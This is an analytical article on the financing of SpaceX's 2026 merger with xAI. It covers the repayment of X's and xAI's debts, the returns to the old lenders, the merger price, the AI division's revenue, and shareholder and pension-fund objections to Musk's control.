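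The price of SpaceX's own deal gives this some support. SpaceX has investment-grade ratings and earns billions of dollars from Starlink, yet the trust's largest set of bonds yields 2.3 percentage points more than the average investment-grade bond did that day. The bonds due in 2031 pay 2.9 points more than US government debt, about twice the spread on SpaceX's ten-year bond in June. A neocloud with no other business would presumably have to pay much more, or might be unable to borrow.

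But some of that extra cost has little to do with AI. Davis Hebert of CreditSights said that SpaceX's June bonds had fallen sharply after the sale, and that the losses had made some clients doubtful about lending to the company again. The structure was also complicated, and many buyers of investment-grade bonds had little experience of lending against chips.

The demand for the deal shows that investors were still willing to put $44 billion into AI chips within a month of Musk's post. It is weaker evidence about the neoclouds, because these investors were relying on SpaceX's unconditional promise to pay rent, which a smaller company could not match.

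Musk gave no figures and named no company that lenders had turned away. He also had a commercial interest in the prediction. MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) points out that SpaceX has its own fast-growing neocloud business and would gain customers if its competitors could not pay for new chips.

Borrowing was already expensive for these companies before the market worsened. In 2025, two subsidiaries of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, had loans with margins comparable to the one on xAI's floating-rate loan. Only new loans to companies like CoreWeave, or failed attempts to get them, would show whether lenders that once charged high rates now refuse to lend at all.

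## Who gained and who carries the risk

The funds that had lent to X and xAI gained most clearly from the repayment. They received cash, with a premium on nearly two-thirds of the debt, and no longer carry the risk that either company will fail. Everyone else involved still depends to some degree on SpaceX's performance.

| Party | Held before | Received | Exposed to now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
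| X's lenders | $12.5 billion of loans secured on X | principal, plus a premium on the B-3 loan | nothing from these loans |
| xAI's lenders | $5 billion of loans and notes | principal plus premiums | nothing from these debts |
| Banks | an unused $1.5 billion credit line to SpaceX | bridge-loan interest and fees from the listing and bonds | a $5 billion credit line |
| xAI's shareholders | shares ranking behind xAI's debts | about a fifth of SpaceX | SpaceX's share price |
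| SpaceX's earlier shareholders | all of a company with little debt | about four-fifths of the merged company | AI losses and the debt that replaced X's and xAI's |
| Buyers of the new shares | cash | 4.2 percent of SpaceX | SpaceX's share price, with very few votes |
| Buyers of the bonds | cash | 5.35 to 6.65 percent interest | SpaceX's ability to pay, in some cases until 2056 |
| Musk | most of the votes in SpaceX and xAI | about 82 percent of the votes in one listed company | shares that he cannot sell until 2027 |

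### What the old lenders earned

Suppose an investor bought $1 million of xAI's notes at face value on 30 June 2025, when Reuters reported that the sale was complete. By 5 March 2026 the notes had earned about $85,000 of interest. SpaceX then repaid the $1 million with a premium of about $173,000. The investor made about $258,000, or 25.8 percent, in just over eight months, equivalent to about 41 percent a year.

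The annual figure overstates the gain, because much of the premium replaced interest that the investor would have earned by July 2027. If the investor reinvested all the money in ordinary junk bonds yielding 7.6 percent until then, the return over the two years would be about 17 percent a year, which is still more than the 12.5 percent that xAI had promised.

Investors in X's loans also did well. An investor who bought the B-3 loan at face value in February 2025 earned about 17 percent in just over a year, including the repayment premium. The B-1 loan paid more interest, but X could repay it without a premium, so an investor who bought it that month at 97 cents on the dollar earned about 15 percent. The banks missed these returns because they had sold the loans about a year before the repayment.

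Some of the noteholders' gain came directly from SpaceX's shareholders. The notes rose in value by about $195 million around the merger, and the noteholders gave SpaceX nothing in return.

### What the merger price did to shareholders

The price SpaceX paid for xAI mattered far more to shareholders than xAI's debts. The merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion, and its earlier shareholders gave up a fifth of SpaceX for four-fifths of xAI. The table shows how they would have fared if xAI's shares were worth more or less than the $250 billion SpaceX paid.

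| True value of xAI's shares ($ billion) | Value of the earlier shareholders' 80 percent ($ billion) | Gain or loss ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 1,120 | +120 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 232.5 | 986 | −14 |
| 113 | 890 | −110 |

In principle, the $250 billion price already allowed for xAI's debts, because it was the value of the shares alone after subtracting them. This is one reply to the claim that SpaceX rescued xAI. If the two sides had forgotten to subtract the $17.5 billion, SpaceX's earlier shareholders would have overpaid by $14 billion, or 1.4 percent of what they owned, as the third row shows.

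The last row uses Musk's March 2025 valuation of xAI and X, which is probably too low for February 2026 because xAI had raised more than $20 billion from shareholders in between. But it shows how much depended on a price that Musk, in effect, agreed with himself. A mistake about xAI's prospects could have cost SpaceX's shareholders several times the debt.

Both groups have since gained on paper. In the spring of 2026, SpaceX bought back a few of its ordinary shares at an average of $105.32, which matches the merger price after the share split. The listing price of $135 was 28 percent higher. Most of that gain was gone by early August, but the shares later recovered. In October, Musk said he planned to give one share to every American child. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) put the cost at about $10.5 billion for 72 million children, or $146 a share.

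The people who bought Twitter with Musk may have gained the most. X's former owners held about 29 percent of xAI in March 2025. If later share sales reduced that to 25 percent, their stake was worth about $62 billion in the merger. Musk had committed up to $33.5 billion to the Twitter purchase.

Musk's own gain from the merger price is harder to work out. He was on both sides, so a high price for xAI helped him only if he owned a larger share of xAI than of SpaceX. At the listing he held about 40 percent of SpaceX, worth roughly $640 billion, excluding stock awards he has yet to earn. Those awards include about 302 million shares, worth $41 billion at the listing price, that depend partly on SpaceX building enormous data centers in space. That gives him a reason to keep spending, but SpaceX's bondholders get nothing extra if he succeeds.

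### Did SpaceX rescue xAI?

The rescue argument is that Starlink's profits now support debts that would be expensive for a loss-making AI business to carry. SpaceX's operating results, which exclude interest, provide considerable evidence for this.

| Operating profit or loss ($ million) | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connectivity (mostly Starlink) | 2,006 | 4,423 | 1,188 | 2,370 |
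| AI (including X) | −1,561 | −6,355 | −2,469 | |
| Space | 21 | −657 | −662 | |
| AI and Space together | −1,540 | −7,012 | −3,131 | about 420 |
| Total | 466 | −2,589 | −1,943 | 2,790 |

The AI division lost $1.2 billion in 2025, even by SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA. The old debts cost about $1.84 billion a year, so X and xAI could pay their lenders only with money from other investors. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* reported that the division's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about a third lower than Twitter's alone in the quarter before Musk bought it.

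Starlink did not earn enough to pay for xAI. In 2025 the Connectivity division had adjusted EBITDA of $7.2 billion and spent $4.2 billion on its own equipment, leaving about $3 billion. The AI division's losses and capital spending came to $14 billion. New shareholders and lenders had to cover most of that. Starlink made both willing to do so, and made the lenders willing to accept a much lower interest rate.

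xAI also probably did not need rescuing from default in February 2026. Before news of the merger, its notes traded at 107 cents on the dollar, more than investors would pay if they expected the company to fail, and it had just raised $20 billion. But in the first quarter, the AI division's adjusted loss and capital spending came to $8.3 billion, a pace that would use up $20 billion in about seven months. Without SpaceX behind it, xAI might have spent less, or sold and rented back more of its chips. The merger seems to have saved xAI from having to keep raising money on its own.

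The arguments for the merger are mostly strategic. Musk wants SpaceX's rockets to launch data centers for xAI, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) described the deal as an attempt to strengthen xAI against competitors that had outdone it. These are reasons for SpaceX to own xAI, but whether $250 billion was a fair price is a separate question.

### Where the risk went

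A second reply to the rescue argument is that everyone is better off if SpaceX borrows in xAI's place, because SpaceX is a stronger borrower. This does reduce interest costs, but not all of the saving is a net gain.

In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, under idealized conditions, how a company finances itself does not change its total value. Refinancing can move the risk of a business from one group of investors to another, but it cannot remove that risk.

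In the example of the bakery and the supermarket, the bakery's lenders lost $40 million of their $100 million when the bakery failed. By refinancing the bakery's debts, the supermarket would save $2.8 million a year in interest, but it would have to bear that $40 million loss itself. If the bakery has a 7 percent chance of failing each year, the supermarket's average loss is $2.8 million a year, which cancels out the saving. The supermarket's owners gain only if the chance of failure is lower than 7 percent.

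At the rate on SpaceX's five-year bonds, refinancing the old debts saves about $840 million a year. If lenders would have lost 40 percent of the $17.5 billion, or $7 billion, in a failure of X and xAI, SpaceX's shareholders break even at a 12 percent annual chance of failure. If lenders would have lost 70 percent, the break-even chance is about 7 percent. Both figures ignore the premiums, which make the deal somewhat worse for SpaceX.

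This calculation assumes that SpaceX would have let xAI fail. It had the legal right to, but it had just paid $250 billion for the company, and the price of the notes suggests that most investors thought it wouldn't. If they were right, SpaceX's shareholders took on most of the risk when SpaceX bought xAI. Repaying the debts a month later then only stopped SpaceX from paying lenders a high rate for a risk its shareholders already carried.

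#### Why refinancing can still create value

Modigliani and Miller's result assumes no taxes, no costs from failure itself, and lenders who price risk correctly, and none of these assumptions is quite true of SpaceX.

Companies in one American group can usually file a joint tax return, so xAI's new losses can reduce the tax on Starlink's profits. On its own, xAI could not have used those losses until it made a profit. This benefit comes from the merger, so SpaceX would have had it without repaying the debts early.

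Default also destroys value, because a failing company pays lawyers, loses staff and customers, and may have to sell its chips in a hurry. SpaceX avoided some of these losses for everyone by making a default at xAI less likely, but it also increased the damage that a collapse in AI could do to its profitable satellite business.

SpaceX probably gained the most from mispricing. The investors who lent to xAI in June 2025 knew little about its finances and may have charged more interest than the risk justified. The notes rose in price before the merger, which fits that view. A borrower gains by replacing overpriced debt. The make-whole premium returned much of that gain on the notes to their holders, but X's B-1 loan had no such protection.

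### Can the AI division pay its own way?

The strongest evidence against the rescue argument came after the repayment. The AI division's revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $2.56 billion in the second and $7.56 billion in the third, according to Gerut. The third-quarter figure was more than Starlink earned.

SpaceX's Connectivity division made $2.37 billion of the company's $2.79 billion operating profit in the third quarter, leaving about $420 million for AI and Space together. If Space lost as much as it did in the first quarter, the AI division made about $1.1 billion. At that rate, the AI division could have paid the interest on the old debts more than twice over.

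Much of this revenue comes from renting out computers. In May, SpaceX agreed to provide about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and competes with xAI. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in May and June. At the full rate, it would pay $3.75 billion in the third quarter, about half of the division's revenue.

The contract is less secure than its length suggests, because after the first three months either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Musk said SpaceX could leave early, and Gizmodo reported that his remark had made the company harder to value. But the chip leases SpaceX agreed to in the autumn require it to pay rent for about five years, whether or not it has customers. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another tenant quickly or use the chips itself.

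In EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), the analyst Craig Moffett argued that the spending on AI needs customers outside the technology industry. SpaceX does not say how much of its AI revenue comes from such customers. If most of its tenants are AI companies that also rely on investors' money, a fall in enthusiasm for AI could hurt SpaceX's revenue and its ability to borrow at the same time.

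It is also hard to tell from one good quarter whether the spending will pay off. The AI division's capital spending was still more than twice its revenue. It looks closer to supporting itself than it did in June, but SpaceX has since committed to far more spending.

### Objections to the merger

Critics have objected mainly to how Musk arranged the merger and to how little say other shareholders have. The repayment has attracted much less attention.

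The timing of the merger helped Musk, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about the legal liability of company directors. If SpaceX and xAI had been public, a merger would ordinarily have involved a committee of independent directors, outside advice on whether the price was fair, and a shareholder vote. Because both were private, Musk could in effect set their relative values, complete the deal and then tell investors. In the blog's view, this would postpone scrutiny until the listing.

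The law may also have helped. Delaware courts often make a controlling shareholder show that the price and the process were fair. Nevada, where Musk set up the two companies used in the merger, generally holds directors personally liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law. SpaceX is a Texas company, so it is unclear how much protection the Nevada companies would provide.

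Public pension funds were the most prominent critics. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) wrote *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* on behalf of New York and California funds with more than $1 trillion. They complained that SpaceX had bought xAI without the independent review usual in such deals, and asked that a majority of unaffiliated shareholders approve any future deals with Musk's companies. The funds could not easily avoid owning SpaceX shares, because they hold the whole market through index funds and expected the company to join the main indexes. The Danish pension fund Akademikerpension refused to invest, according to Gizmodo.

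Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the SEC to delay SpaceX's listing (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO*, 2026). She complained of gaps in the company's accounts and a "massive and opaque xAI merger". The SEC let the listing go ahead two days later. The SEC checks whether a company has disclosed what it should, not whether its shares are a good investment, so the decision was not a judgment on the merger.

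*SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, also criticized the disclosure in a letter to the SEC four days after the shares began trading. The group said the filing failed to mention the departure of xAI's co-founders. About half of the original 12 had left by March, which matters because SpaceX bought xAI partly for its talent.

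#### Earlier lawsuits over Musk's companies

The closest precedent is Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, an indebted solar company with close ties to Musk. Tesla shareholders sued over what they called a $2.6 billion bailout, but Musk won, according to Crypto News Navigator.

Tesla shareholders also sued over xAI in 2024. According to Quartz, they alleged that Musk had moved AI staff and Nvidia chips from Tesla to xAI, and had founded xAI to develop products meant for Tesla. If they are right, some of the value SpaceX paid for belonged to Tesla's shareholders.

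### How little say other shareholders have

SpaceX's Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Musk owns about 92 percent of them. According to SpaceX, this gave him 82.4 percent of the votes after the listing. Buyers of the new shares supplied almost half of all the money shareholders had paid into the company but got less than 1 percent of the votes.

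Musk would keep control of the board even if his share of the total vote fell. The Council of Institutional Investors noted in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) that Class B holders elect 51 percent of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. Nasdaq's rules do not require a company controlled in this way to have a majority of independent directors. SpaceX's charter also lets Musk compete with the company through his other businesses. The council, which represents pension funds and other large investors, asked SpaceX to give all shares equal votes within seven years.

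Shareholders who can't outvote Musk will also find it hard to sue him. To bring a claim on the company's behalf, they must own 3 percent of its shares, which would have cost about $53 billion at the listing price. Other disputes go to a Texas business court or to private arbitration, and shareholders can't bring class actions. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reported that lawyers were certain someone would challenge these untested rules. They also warned that the rules could backfire by leaving SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

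American law gives buyers of the new shares one stronger right. They can recover losses caused by a misleading prospectus if they can show that their shares came from that offering. Once insiders start selling older shares, it is practically impossible to tell those from the new ones. Companies usually make insiders wait 180 days before selling, but SpaceX let many of them sell up to a fifth of their shares soon after its second-quarter results. *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream* (Condon, 2026) reported in early August that they could begin selling. Someone who bought shares on the market after that would struggle to bring such a claim over what the prospectus said about xAI.

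SpaceX has handled its possible merger with Tesla more cautiously. Both companies have set up special board committees to study closer ties, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Tesla has long had public shareholders who can object, and SpaceX now has them too. But Musk called the merger a "good idea" the week SpaceX confirmed that its committee existed, and he can replace most of the board the committee reports to.
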